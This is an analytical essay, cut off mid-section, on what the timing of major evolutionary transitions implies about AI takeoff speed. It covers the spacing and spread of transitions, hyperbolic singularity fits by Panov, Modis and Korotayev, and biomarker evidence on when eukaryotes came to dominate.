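# What evolutionary transitions imply about the speed of AI takeoff

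## Major transitions, AI takeoff and the durations that must be kept apart

The major transitions in evolution are a few changes in the history of life, such as the origin of complex cells, animals and human language. Each created a new kind of individual or a new way of storing and passing on information. AI takeoff is the period when artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it and transforms the world. Several writers, many of them biologists, have suggested that digital technology or AI is the next major transition. If they are right, the timing of the earlier transitions might be evidence of how fast takeoff will go.

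People have drawn two opposite forecasts from comparing AI to major evolutionary transitions. Some argue that transitions have come at shrinking intervals, so another is due soon and will be abrupt. Others argue that past transitions took very long to spread, in some cases hundreds of millions of years, so AI will change the world slowly. The first forecast uses the time between transitions, and the second uses the time each took to spread. These are easy to confuse because both can be described as how long a transition "takes".

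### What counts as a major transition

The term "major transitions" comes from a 1995 book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. Some lineages have become far more complex over about 3.5 billion years, although natural selection does not guarantee this and most bacteria have stayed close to their ancient form. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry proposed that the increase came through a series of rare reorganisations, and listed eight.

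*The Major Transitions in Evolution* (Okasha, 2022), a philosopher's review of the same title as the book, distinguishes two ways the book characterises a transition. The first is a change in how organisms store and transmit information. The second, which applies in many cases, is that entities that could once replicate on their own become able to replicate only as parts of a larger whole. For example, mitochondria, the compartments that supply complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria and can no longer reproduce outside the cell. *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information in Ecosystem Transformations* (Robin, Denton and colleagues, 2021) calls the two classes "Information Leaps" and "Fusions".

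Fusions come in two forms. In a fraternal transition, units of the same kind join or stay together, as cells do in an animal's body. In an egalitarian transition, units of different kinds combine, as the bacterial ancestor of mitochondria did with its host.

Biologists disagree about whether fusions and information leaps belong on one list. Szathmáry's *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015) defends the double definition as "a feature rather than a bug". As Okasha reconstructs the argument, a new individual often cannot hold together without a new channel of inheritance. In a body with specialised tissues, every cell carries much the same genes, so a liver cell needs some other way to ensure that its daughter cells are also liver cells. An insect colony needs signals to hold together.

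Okasha accepts that the two often go together but would count only the formation of new higher-level units, partly because a general theory needs events that are alike in some definite respect. In *What are the major transitions?*, Herron (2020) reaches a similar conclusion. He would drop the genetic code and human language and add neglected cases in which new populations of individuals did emerge.

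The table sets the original list beside Szathmáry's revision and the narrow definition.

| Transition on the 1995 list | Separate entry in 2015? | Counts on the narrow definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules to molecules enclosed in compartments (protocells) | Yes | Yes |
| Independent genes to chromosomes | No, part of the origin of protocells | Yes |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme to DNA genes and protein enzymes | Yes, as the genetic code and prokaryotic cells | No |
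| Prokaryotes (simple cells such as bacteria) to eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | Yes | Yes |
| Asexual clones to sexual populations | No, part of the origin of eukaryotes | No |
| Single-celled eukaryotes to animals, plants and fungi | Yes | Yes |
| Solitary animals to colonies with non-reproductive castes | Yes | Yes |
| Primate societies to human societies with language | Yes | No |

Szathmáry's revision also added the origin of plastids, the photosynthetic compartments of algae and plants, which brought his total to seven. He divided each transition into phases, in which the higher-level unit forms, then maintains itself against conflict among its parts, then evolves further. A date for the "origin" of a transition therefore marks one point in a process that may have been long.

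A transition can be called major without having quickly remade the living world. Szathmáry's theory concerns the complexity of organisms, not of ecosystems, and he grants that one can still regard the Earth as a habitat dominated by prokaryotes. Koonin (2016) similarly writes in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* that simpler and more complex forms coexist after a transition. When writers say that eukaryotes or animals rose to dominance, they can only mean that these organisms came to shape ecosystems, since bacteria never disappeared.

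The list also includes transitions that were not steps toward human beings. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) point out in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that naked mole-rat colonies qualify as a major transition but have nothing to do with human origins. Some transitions happened repeatedly. Okasha cites an estimate that multicellular life evolved at least sixteen times.

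Proposals to add AI or digital technology to the list fall into both classes. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp argued for adding digital information. Robin and colleagues suggest that information authored by computer algorithms may help prepare a future transition that merges living and non-living systems. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, instead considers a fusion in which people and AI devices come to replicate as one unit. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (who co-wrote the 1995 book) have raised the possibility of a transition in AI systems that themselves undergo selection.

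### AI takeoff and the ways of measuring its speed

*Takeoff*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, distinguishes takeoff speed from what AI researchers call timelines. Timelines concern how long it will be until transformative AI arrives, and takeoff speed concerns what happens afterwards. The chapter also separates speed from continuity. Very rapid progress can follow a smooth and predictable curve, and slow progress can include surprising jumps. An "abrupt" takeoff might therefore be short or discontinuous, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

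Researchers measure takeoff speed in several ways, most directly by tracking capability. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which is the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades to centuries, moderate if months to years, and fast if minutes to days.

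In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson used different endpoints, modelling the transition from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. According to the essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he predicted that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

A second approach uses economic output. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that takeoff would probably be slow because, before anyone builds a very powerful system, someone will build a slightly worse version that already transforms the world. To make the claim testable, he defined takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

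Even a "slow" takeoff in this sense requires very rapid growth. An economy that grows at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years it must grow at about 19 percent a year, and to double in one year it must grow at 100 percent. If world output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and doubled again during 2035, Christiano's test would classify this as a slow takeoff, even though both doublings happened within six years. If growth instead stayed near 3 percent until output doubled in a single year, the takeoff would be fast. The test depends on whether a period of very rapid growth comes before a period of even more rapid growth. It does not set how long the transformation lasts, so a takeoff that is slow for Christiano could easily count as moderate for Bostrom.

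In its general form, the test is whether, every time the economy doubles in *n* years, it had already completed a doubling in 4*n* years or less before that interval began. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, set out to check this against historical estimates of world output. This version applies to farming and industry as much as to AI, because it compares each acceleration with the one before it.

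The essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using economic growth as a proxy for takeoff speed. Sarma and colleagues note that a company's systems might improve enormously inside its laboratories before the company deploys them, in which case capability would have taken off while economic output had barely changed.

Diffusion is the adoption of an existing capability across the economy and society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or security. In their example, a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. The gaps between these stages have sometimes been long. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity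 gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. Sarma and colleagues caution that software spreads far more easily than electric motors did, and that capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

Takeoff, as defined at the start, includes both a gain in ability and a transformation of the world, so it has a single speed only if capability, output and diffusion increase at roughly the same rate.

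### Spacing, delay, rise and spread time

The evolutionary record contains several durations as well, and the eukaryotes can illustrate all of them.

*Spacing* is the time between the origin of one transition and the origin of the next. Mills and colleagues date the oldest unequivocal eukaryote fossils to about 1.65 billion years ago. Animals first appear in the fossil record shortly before the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. If a list includes no transition between eukaryotes and animals, the spacing is roughly 1.1 billion years. Adding plastids, which originated more than 1.03 billion years ago, splits that interval in two.

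The dates are also less certain than they look. A fossil shows only that a group existed by a certain time, and Mills and colleagues report that the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes may have lived hundreds of millions of years before or after the oldest eukaryote fossils.

*Delay* is the time from a transition's origin to the start of its rise to dominance. For eukaryotes, the delay was about a billion years. Robin and colleagues recount that eukaryotes remained a minor part of ecosystems dominated by bacteria for what geologists call the "boring billion".

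*Rise* is the time the change takes to go from minor presence to dominance. Large multicellular eukaryotes spread during the Ediacaran and Cambrian periods, which together lasted about 150 million years. This total is a generous upper bound on their rise if we count it as complete by the end of the Cambrian.

*Spread time* is delay plus rise. For eukaryotes it was about 1.1 billion years, most of which was delay. Quoting only the total makes the change look gradual, but measuring the rise separately shows that a comparatively quick transformation followed a long quiet period.

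In this example, spacing and spread time are nearly equal because the origin of animals helped make eukaryotes dominant, so the two intervals end at about the same time. People can therefore cite the same billion years as evidence of how often transitions occur or of how slowly they spread. In general the two durations can differ, since a new transition may originate while the previous one is still marginal or long after it has become dominant.

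The time from today to the next origin also matters for forecasting. It equals the predicted spacing between origins minus the time since the last one. If a trend implied a spacing of 80 years and the last origin was 60 years ago, the wait would be 20 years. If AI's origin as a transition has already happened, the trend in spacing could at most have been used to predict a date that has now passed.

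These durations correspond only roughly to the AI terms. The wait until the next origin resembles an AI timeline. The delay resembles the decades between the first electric factories and the gains in productivity. The rise most closely matches takeoff when one measures takeoff by output or diffusion. Bostrom's measure has no obvious counterpart among these durations, because a system can gain ability before it spreads.

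The forecast of a near and abrupt transition extrapolates from the intervals between past transitions, while the forecast of a slow one extrapolates from how long past transitions took to spread. Both extrapolations could be correct, since a transition might originate in 2030, as the shrinking intervals implied, and still need two centuries to become dominant. The forecasts contradict each other only if we also assume that transitions which closely follow the last one must spread quickly.

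## The case for a near and abrupt shift: transitions at shrinking intervals

The case for a near and abrupt shift starts with the limits on natural selection, which can work only as fast as organisms copy their information, vary it and lose the variants that do badly. A transition that speeds up copying or produces better variants therefore speeds up everything that follows, including the search that leads to the next transition. If this is right, transitions themselves shorten the gaps between them, and a technology that improves itself would be one more step in a very old process.

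*Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) compares how life and human culture have stored information. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that probably carried the first genes, has a copying error rate between one in ten thousand and one in a million. DNA lowered the rate to between one in 100 million and one in 10 billion. A lower error rate lets a lineage keep a longer genome intact. The genomes of RNA viruses have at most about 30,000 letters, while the largest genomes of cellular organisms have more than 100 billion. Language later let people pass on what they had learned in their lifetimes, and writing and printing made the copies more accurate. Computers copy files almost without error and at almost no cost.

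The source of variation also changed, from random genetic mutations to edits of digital text, most of which people make on purpose. Gillings and colleagues compare this to Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on improvements they acquire during life. Digital information also recombines more freely than genes, since a program can in principle draw on everything anyone has stored. An AI system that proposed changes to its own design, tested them and kept the best would combine directed variation with the copying speed of software.

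Other writers generalize this idea. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, cites Graeme Snooks, who argued that genetic and technological change both accelerate because the outputs of one paradigm become the inputs of the next. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, applies this to AI, arguing that evolution and technology both build new abilities by recombining old ones, so each new ability adds to what can be recombined. Erden describes a technological singularity as a period in which major breakthroughs come within very short times, which would continue an acceleration that began with life. AI is especially important in this account because it could take over scientific discovery, which supplies new abilities to recombine.

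The mechanism fits the later transitions better than the earlier ones. Complex cells and animals did not pass on their genes faster than their ancestors did. The fastest known bacterium doubles in about ten minutes, and no animal reproduces nearly that quickly. A defender can answer that sexual reproduction, which arose with complex cells, gave selection more variation to work on. Language, by contrast, spreads new behaviour quickly, but speakers copy one another far less accurately than cells copy DNA. Faster inheritance therefore describes the transitions from language onwards well. For the first three billion years, the argument has to rely on richer variation and a growing stock of parts.

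### The timeline of Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp

Gillings and colleagues also give the best-known short timeline of the acceleration. The table lists their intervals and shows which of the durations defined earlier each one measures.

| Step | Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| DNA genomes to eukaryotes | 1 billion years | Spacing |
| Eukaryotes to multicellular organisms with a nervous system | About 2 billion years | Spacing |
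| Nervous systems to brains capable of language | 500 million years | Spacing |
| Language to writing | 100,000 years | Spacing |
| Writing to the printing press | 4,500 years | Spacing |
| Digital share of stored information, from under 1 percent to over 99 percent | Under 30 years | Spread |

The second interval is twice as long as the first, so the intervals do not shrink at every step, but this may be an artefact of dating. Gillings and colleagues put the start of DNA-based life at 3.8 billion years ago. If we date eukaryotes by their oldest unequivocal fossils, at about 1.65 billion years ago, the first interval becomes roughly 2.1 billion years and the second roughly 1.1 billion, and the acceleration holds from the start. But the early part of the trend is weakly supported, because it depends on the date of one event.

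The last row has a different problem. It measures a rise, which is one part of spread time, while the other rows measure spacings. The comparable spacing is between the printing press, in the mid-fifteenth century, and the first electronic digital computers, in the 1940s, which is about 500 years. With that figure, the final step shortens the interval by a factor of nine, from 4,500 years to 500, rather than by a factor of 150.

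Even as a measure of spread, the figure of 30 years needs careful interpretation. It describes the digital share of all stored information. Gillings and colleagues also report that the amount of digital information doubled about every two and a half years, which multiplies it about 4,000 times in 30 years. That growth alone would raise the digital share from 1 percent to about 98 percent, even if no existing books or films were digitized. The change was fast and real, but most of it could have come from new data rather than the conversion of old data.

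Gillings and colleagues argue that the next transition, which merges technology, biology and society, is already under way. On that view, we cannot use the shrinking intervals to predict when it will start.

### From a list of milestones to a hyperbolic trend

Five spacings are too few to support a curve, so the quantitative version of the argument uses longer lists. The physicist Theodore Modis published the most influential list in 2002. Modis (2024) explains in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that he drew on thirteen sources and grouped their events into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reproduced the milestones in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, as part of his case that a technological singularity would arrive around 2045.

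Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled a separate list of nineteen "biospheric revolutions" at about the same time. It begins with the origin of life four billion years ago and ends with the information revolution of 1950. Panov concedes that there is no exact method for selecting them and offers the list as a hypothesis. He also says that moving each date by up to 30 percent of its distance from the present would not harm the analysis.

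Few of these events are major transitions in the biologists' sense. Modis included the first flowering plants and the wheel, and Panov included the extinction of the dinosaurs and the start of the Middle Ages. A curve fitted to such lists predicts when the next event of roughly that kind will happen, and that event might be a far smaller change than the origin of complex cells.

Panov found that his events follow a simple rule, in which each interval is a fixed fraction of the one before. He wrote it as

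tₙ = S − T/αⁿ

Here tₙ is the date of the nth event, S is the date when the events converge, T is the time from the first event to S, and α is the factor by which each interval shrinks. His best fit was α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and S = 2004 ± 15 years. A hyperbolic trend follows from this rule in three steps.

1. After event n, the time left until S is S − tₙ = T/αⁿ. Each event therefore leaves 1/α, or about 37 percent, of the time that the previous event left.
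2. The interval from event n to the next event is T/αⁿ − T/αⁿ⁺¹, which equals (1 − 1/α)(S − tₙ). The wait is always the same share of the time left, about 63 percent.
3. The rate of events is one divided by the interval. This gives α/(α − 1) divided by S − tₙ, or about 1.6/(S − tₙ).

A rate that grows as one over the time left to a fixed date S, the singularity date, follows a hyperbolic trend. The intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, just as a walker who covers 63 percent of the remaining distance to a wall with each stride can take infinitely many strides without passing it. The formula gives an infinite rate at S.

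This differs from ordinary exponential growth, which becomes very large but never infinite on any particular date. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, criticises Kurzweil for calling the pattern exponential. Both descriptions are compatible with Panov's rule, under which the rate is multiplied by α at every event, so it grows exponentially when plotted against the number of events and hyperbolically against calendar years. Modis uses event numbers and calls the trend exponential, but he describes the same kind of runaway process.

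Korotayev took the milestones that Kurzweil had borrowed from Modis, converted each interval into a rate, and searched for the hyperbola that fitted best. With t as the calendar year, the result was

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

with an R² of 0.999, meaning that the curve accounts for almost all the variation in the rates. An intuitive way to read it is that the spacing is about half the time left. Two billion years before the singularity date, milestones come about once in a billion years. Two thousand years before it they come about once in a thousand years, and two hundred years before it about once a century.

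Korotayev then did the same with Panov's list and got a numerator of 1.886 and a singularity date of 2027. The two lists had no sources in common, and the origin of life was the only event with roughly the same name and date in both. Korotayev had many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events, and he writes that he began to take their calculations seriously only when he saw that the results agreed. This agreement is reasonable evidence that the pattern does not come from one author's idiosyncrasies. Both authors could still share a bias, such as a tendency to remember more of the recent past. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised that possibility about a similar series in which each interval is half the one before.

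The singularity date is also much less certain than an R² of 0.999 suggests. Life began about four billion years ago, so moving the singularity from 2004 to 2029 changes its distance from that event by less than one part in a hundred million. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the last few entries in the list. Panov calculated 2004 from his list, while Korotayev applied a different method to the same list and got 2027. Korotayev also mentions Sergey Grinchenko, who calculated 1981 from his own series, and the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 got 1921 from one calculation and 2025 from another.

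### What the trend predicts for the years since 2000

Korotayev's fit implies that the spacing between transitions in any year is the number of years left until 2029 divided by 2.054. Comparable transitions should therefore have been about 14 years apart in 2000, and should be about 1.5 years apart in 2026. These figures depend on Korotayev's convention of assigning each rate to the start of its interval. He notes that, according to calculations by Alexey Fomin, assigning it to the middle would replace 2.054 with a number closer to 1 than to 2. With a value of 1, the spacings would be 29 years in 2000 and three years in 2026.

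If we start from the last milestone on the list, in 1995, and apply Korotayev's formula repeatedly, the next milestones fall in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Each should be comparable to the Industrial Revolution, or to the cluster of the 1940s and 1950s that includes nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA.

Four such events are hard to name. A defender might propose smartphones and social media, gene editing, deep learning and large language models. Modis's extrapolation of the runaway trend predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but when he reviewed the forecast he reported many small advances and nothing on the scale of the Internet. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, has since accepted one new milestone, the emergence of AI in 2023. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, lists it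 as "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", so several of the defender's candidates count as a single milestone.

The lack of an agreed milestone for 2024 or 2026 might only mean that people cannot recognise one until long afterwards. That explains the lack of one for 2012 less well, since Modis listed the Internet as a milestone just seven years after the date he gave it. The trend also implies more milestones each year. Modis (2012) pointed out that it implied more in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. Panov's singularity date has passed, and its margin of error ended in 2019.

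Even if one treats AI as an event that the trend predicted, the trend also predicted many comparable events around it, each following sooner than the last, and Modis counts only one in 28 years.

### From a short spacing to an abrupt change

Even if the trend had held and a new transition were due within eighteen months, an abrupt takeoff would follow only if the time transitions take to spread shrank in step with the intervals between them. The curve cannot show this, because it gives only a single date for each event, not how long the event lasted.

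Modis's method assumes that change is abrupt. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, during which the system "survives unchanged". He takes this idea from the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which species change in brief bursts between long periods of stability. If every milestone is a sudden jump followed by stability, closely spaced milestones do mean rapid change, but his data do not test whether milestones follow this pattern.

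The dates also mix different durations. In his 2025 list, which covers only human history, Modis dates each milestone to when people began to feel its impact, not to when it first appeared. AI has been a research field since the 1950s, so under this rule it appears at 2023, after the Internet. In the terms used here, he measures from one rise to the next and leaves out the delay. The older list that Korotayev analysed places the first eukaryotes two billion years ago, long before they dominated any ecosystem. The early part of that curve therefore uses dates of origin for some events that would be dated a billion years or more later under the rule Modis applies to AI.

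A reasonable argument supports the missing premise. A faster channel of inheritance speeds up the spread of whatever it carries. A useful gene can spread only as fast as its bearers reproduce, whereas a useful technique can spread through conversation and a useful program can reach any connected computer. If AI designs other AI systems and distributes them as software, those systems might spread faster than any earlier technology.

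The argument is strongest for things that consist of information. Power stations, factories and laws do not copy themselves, and American factories took decades to benefit from electricity after adopting it. Gillings and colleagues note that even digital information depends on a supply of energy, and that data centres grew from 1 percent to almost 3 percent of global electricity use in a decade. They calculate that stored digital information will match the information in all the DNA on Earth around 2124, which would complete the digital transition in roughly 150 years. That is very short on the timescale of the fossil record, but it would be a slow takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

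Even if each transition remains slow to spread, shrinking intervals between origins can speed up overall change, because more transitions are under way at once and their effects overlap. Suppose that each milestone delivers its effects evenly over 50 years. Under Korotayev's formula, the rate of new origins rises almost tenfold between 2000 and 2026, but the total rate of change rises only about threefold, because most of what people experience in 2026 comes from milestones that began earlier. Overall change therefore accelerates with a lag and much less sharply than the rate of new origins. This acceleration is a cumulative effect of many transitions, so it gives no reason to expect any one transition, such as AI, to be abrupt.

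### The singularity date as an inflection point

Korotayev thinks the singularity date on his curve is near an inflection point, where acceleration ends and a long slowdown begins. He doesn't predict an explosion, because a nearly identical curve has already failed.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot showed in a paper titled "Doomsday" that world population had followed a hyperbola for almost two thousand years. Their formula made the population infinite on 13 November 2026. Korotayev's version divides 215,000 million by the number of years left until 2027, and it fits the population estimates from 1000 to 1970 with an R² of 0.996. It gives about 3.8 billion people for 1970, which is close to the actual figure, but 215 billion for 2026, when the actual figure is about 8 billion. Population stopped following the curve in the early 1970s, half a century before the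 singularity date.

Korotayev infers from this that the acceleration of milestones has probably broken down as well. He also argues that in human history the two curves describe one process, in which a larger population contains more potential inventors, inventions allow the Earth to support more people, and those people produce the next inventions sooner. Fomin's calculations support this link. Between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8, and the intervals between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. If the rate of milestones is proportional to population, it should have left its hyperbola when population did. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a later version of the paper, keeps both the fit and this conclusion.

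The population mechanism can explain only the human part of the curve, because there were no inventors before humans. Korotayev's hyperbola runs smoothly through both biological evolution and human history, so either some wider mechanism produced the same curve before humans, or the smoothness comes partly from the choice of events. Either way, the explanation for a slowdown has better support than the explanation for four billion years of acceleration.

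Modis reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. He assumes that his milestones are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the time before the next. He then fits an exponential and a bell-shaped curve to these values. The exponential rises forever, while the bell-shaped curve describes the growth rate of a process that starts slowly, accelerates until its midpoint and then levels off. The two curves fit the older milestones about equally well and differ mainly at the most recent point, which the exponential overestimates.

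The bell-shaped curve put the next two milestones after the Internet in 2033 and 2078. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis suggested that the one near 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He now dates the arrival of AI to 2023, ten years earlier than the bell-shaped curve predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential did. The evidence against the exponential comes mostly from the four further milestones it predicted by 2021.

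The slowdown is easier to assess in Modis's latest list, where the most recent intervals between milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The intervals shrank by more than half at each of the first two steps, then not at all, then by about 40 percent. The acceleration has weakened, but the intervals have not yet started to lengthen. The bell-shaped curve now puts the next milestone at about 2050, some 27 years after the last one. If something as important as the Internet or AI appeared well before then, for example in the early 2030s, it would cast serious doubt on Modis's reading.

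The theory behind the bell shape is less convincing than the list. Modis compares society to cream mixing into coffee, which is simple to describe before stirring and once fully mixed, but complicated in between. He equates complexity with the rate at which entropy, a measure of disorder, increases, so he expects complexity to peak and then decline. He acknowledges that this relationship follows from his definitions and does not hold in all cases. The analogy does not show that human society is now halfway through such a process.

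The assumption of equal importance matters more for AI. If AI counts for exactly as much as the Internet, its arrival 28 years later is evidence of a slowdown. If it is a change on the scale of language or complex cells, the list should give it far more weight, and the calculation no longer works. Modis defends the assumption by arguing that every milestone reshaped later human development. But the comparison with major transitions was supposed to determine, not assume, whether AI is an ordinary milestone or an exceptional one.

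Other writers locate the turning point differently. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, observes that innovation in a field often accelerates, passes an inflection point and matures, and he asks whether technological society as a whole will do the same. He notes that the percentage growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s at about 2.2 percent a year, and he expects energy and other resources to affect when the slowdown comes. With different resources, the acceleration might have ended one step earlier or continued for one more. On this account, the acceleration cannot continue past the fitted singularity date but could stop before it.

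Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked* reports that Leonid and Anton Grinin place one singularity in 2018, followed by a deceleration, and expect a new wave of acceleration from 2030 to lead to another in about 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. Here too, a singularity is a change in the type of growth, from hyperbolic acceleration to something slower. *The Singularity in Big History*, an introduction to a volume of essays on the subject, shows that its contributors disagree about whether a pattern exists at all. Their views include a continuing trend towards a technological singularity, a bounded curve like Modis's, and no pattern.

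An S-shaped process changes fastest at its inflection point, and LePoire stresses that progress continues afterwards. If Modis is right, people alive today are seeing the fastest change in history, with a major milestone about once in a generation. But change would not accelerate further, so the intervals between milestones would not shrink to years and then to months.

### Whether AI could replace the lost feedback

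The inflection reading depends on the claim that population growth drove the acceleration and has since slowed. Those who expect an abrupt shift can reply that AI might supply the same feedback by other means.

In the population model, growth per person is proportional to the number of people, so total growth is proportional to the square of the population. When population doubles, its growth quadruples, which makes the curve hyperbolic. This feedback loop needs people to produce more technology and that technology to lead to more people. It weakened during the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families that accompanies economic development, because richer societies stopped turning their gains into more children.

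If AI systems can do research, the number of researchers no longer depends on births, or on the twenty years it takes to raise and educate each person. Better AI would yield better chips and algorithms, which would allow more and better AI researchers to run, and these would improve AI again. Erden describes such a cycle, in which a system with a better model of the world acts more effectively, modifies its surroundings to suit its goals, gathers more knowledge and so improves its model. Such a loop could restart the acceleration that Korotayev considers finished, and could run faster than the original.

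A feedback loop does not always produce a runaway. If the amount of growth rises more than proportionally with the level already reached, as it did with population, the formula reaches infinity in a finite time. If it rises exactly in proportion, growth is exponential and has no singularity date. If it rises less than proportionally, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find, percentage growth declines. The reply therefore holds only if AI research improves AI strongly enough to overcome diminishing returns and the time needed to build hardware. Erden doubted that the systems of early 2025 could begin the process, mainly because they lost old knowledge when they learned something new. Judging how far later systems have come requires measurements of AI progress, which a list of milestones ending in 1995 does not provide.

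The reply also makes the case for an abrupt shift depend mainly on a theory about automated research. If population growth drove the old trend and the trend broke around 1970, we cannot use the old intervals to predict when a different feedback will take over or how strong it will be. An abrupt shift remains possible, but the billions of years of earlier history add little evidence for one.

Several supporters of the inflection reading leave room for this outcome. Panov, LePoire and colleagues argue in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity* that evolution cannot keep accelerating as it has, so its mode must change near the singularity date. They divide history into a decelerating "arm", from the Big Bang to the formation of planets, and an accelerating one, from life to civilisation, and they ask what a third might be. AI that surpasses human intelligence in every respect might develop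 independently of humanity. If people cannot create such AI, humanity and AI may form a single system at a new level. Panov and colleagues suggest that the third arm might slow down again, but leave the question open.

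## The case for a slow shift: how long eukaryotes and animals took to dominate

The forecast of a slow shift relies on spread time, which was about 1.1 billion years for eukaryotes. Animals, ants and human language also existed long before they changed much around them. If even the most successful evolutionary changes stayed marginal for so long, AI might too. This argument works only if the delays are real rather than gaps in the evidence, and if a long delay makes a slow rise more likely. The second condition matters because the rise is the part that most resembles takeoff.

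### The first eukaryotes

Most early eukaryote fossils are microscopic capsules that palaeontologists cannot assign to any living group. Palaeontologists distinguish them from large bacteria by looking for cells that combine a width of more than a tenth of a millimetre, spines or other outgrowths, and a wall with a complex structure (Anderson, Mughal and Wedlake, *Proterozoic microfossils continue to provide new insights*, 2024). Fossils with this combination occur in rocks from about 1.65 billion years ago onwards. *The earliest history of eukaryotic life* (Cohen and Kodner, 2021) dates the first certain eukaryote fossils to between 1.7 and 1.5 billion years ago.

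These fossils date the whole eukaryote branch, including lines that later died out. The last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes may have lived much later. The oldest fossil that clearly belongs to a living group, a red alga from Arctic Canada, is about 1.05 billion years old, so the ancestor must have lived at least that long ago. Researchers narrow the date with molecular clocks, which compare the genes of two lineages to estimate when they separated, using dated fossils to set the rate of change. The estimates that Cohen and Kodner collect for this ancestor run mostly from 2 billion to 1 billion years ago. The eukaryotes' delay could therefore be several hundred million years longer or shorter than the usual figure of a billion, depending on which event counts as the origin.

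### How steroid fossils show what fed the oceans

A few fossils can show that a group existed, but not whether it was common. To estimate abundance, geochemists study the remains of fats, which can survive in rock long after the cells have decayed.

1. Eukaryotes build sterols, such as cholesterol, into their cell membranes. Many bacteria make a related family of molecules, the hopanoids.
2. After burial, both kinds of molecule lose their reactive parts and leave tough carbon skeletons. Sterols become steranes, and hopanoids become hopanes.
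3. The ratio of hopanes to steranes in a rock gives a rough measure of how much of the buried material came from bacteria and how much from eukaryotes.
4. The number of carbon atoms in a sterane narrows down its source. According to *Common origin of sterol biosynthesis points to a feeding strategy shift*, most animals and multicellular red algae rely on sterols with 27 carbon atoms and most fungi on sterols with 28, while sterols with 29 are common in green algae and plants.

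In *The Rise of Algae in Cryogenian oceans and the emergence of animals* (2017), Brocks, Jarrett and colleagues used this record to argue that bacteria were the only significant primary producers in the oceans before the Cryogenian period (720 to 635 million years ago). Primary producers make food from sunlight or chemical energy, and all other organisms depend on them. Molecular clocks put the origin of the main group of algae at 1.7 to 1.4 billion years ago, so algae seem to have existed for at least 700 million years before they mattered much in the open sea.

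*Food sources for the Ediacara biota communities* compiles measurements from the Tonian, the period just before the Cryogenian. In about 70 percent of them, hopanes outnumber steranes by more than 29 to one, and 43 percent of the samples with hopanes contain no detectable steranes. In rocks from the last 541 million years, the most common ratio of hopanes to steranes is about 1.3 to one.

Heat can destroy steranes, so their absence is harder to interpret than their presence. *Microbial assemblage and palaeoenvironmental reconstruction of the 1.38 Ga Velkerri Formation* reports hopanes but no steranes in northern Australian rock layers that are about 1.38 billion years old and never became very hot. Hopanes break down at about the same temperatures, so heat cannot explain the missing steranes. Either the organisms that make sterols were rare or absent, or other microbes ate the sterols before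 burial.

Contamination causes the opposite error. For more than a decade, steranes in rocks up to 2.7 billion years old led researchers to believe that eukaryotes were much older than their fossils, until cleaner drilling showed that the molecules were modern. Hoshino, Poshibaeva and colleagues (2017), in *Cryogenian evolution of stigmasteroid biosynthesis*, therefore analysed the inside and outside of each rock separately. They trusted the steroids in only 61 of the 158 rocks they studied. Combined with reliable published results, this gave them 35 samples from before the Cryogenian, from five sites around the world, and none contained ordinary 29-carbon steranes.

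### The protosterol biota

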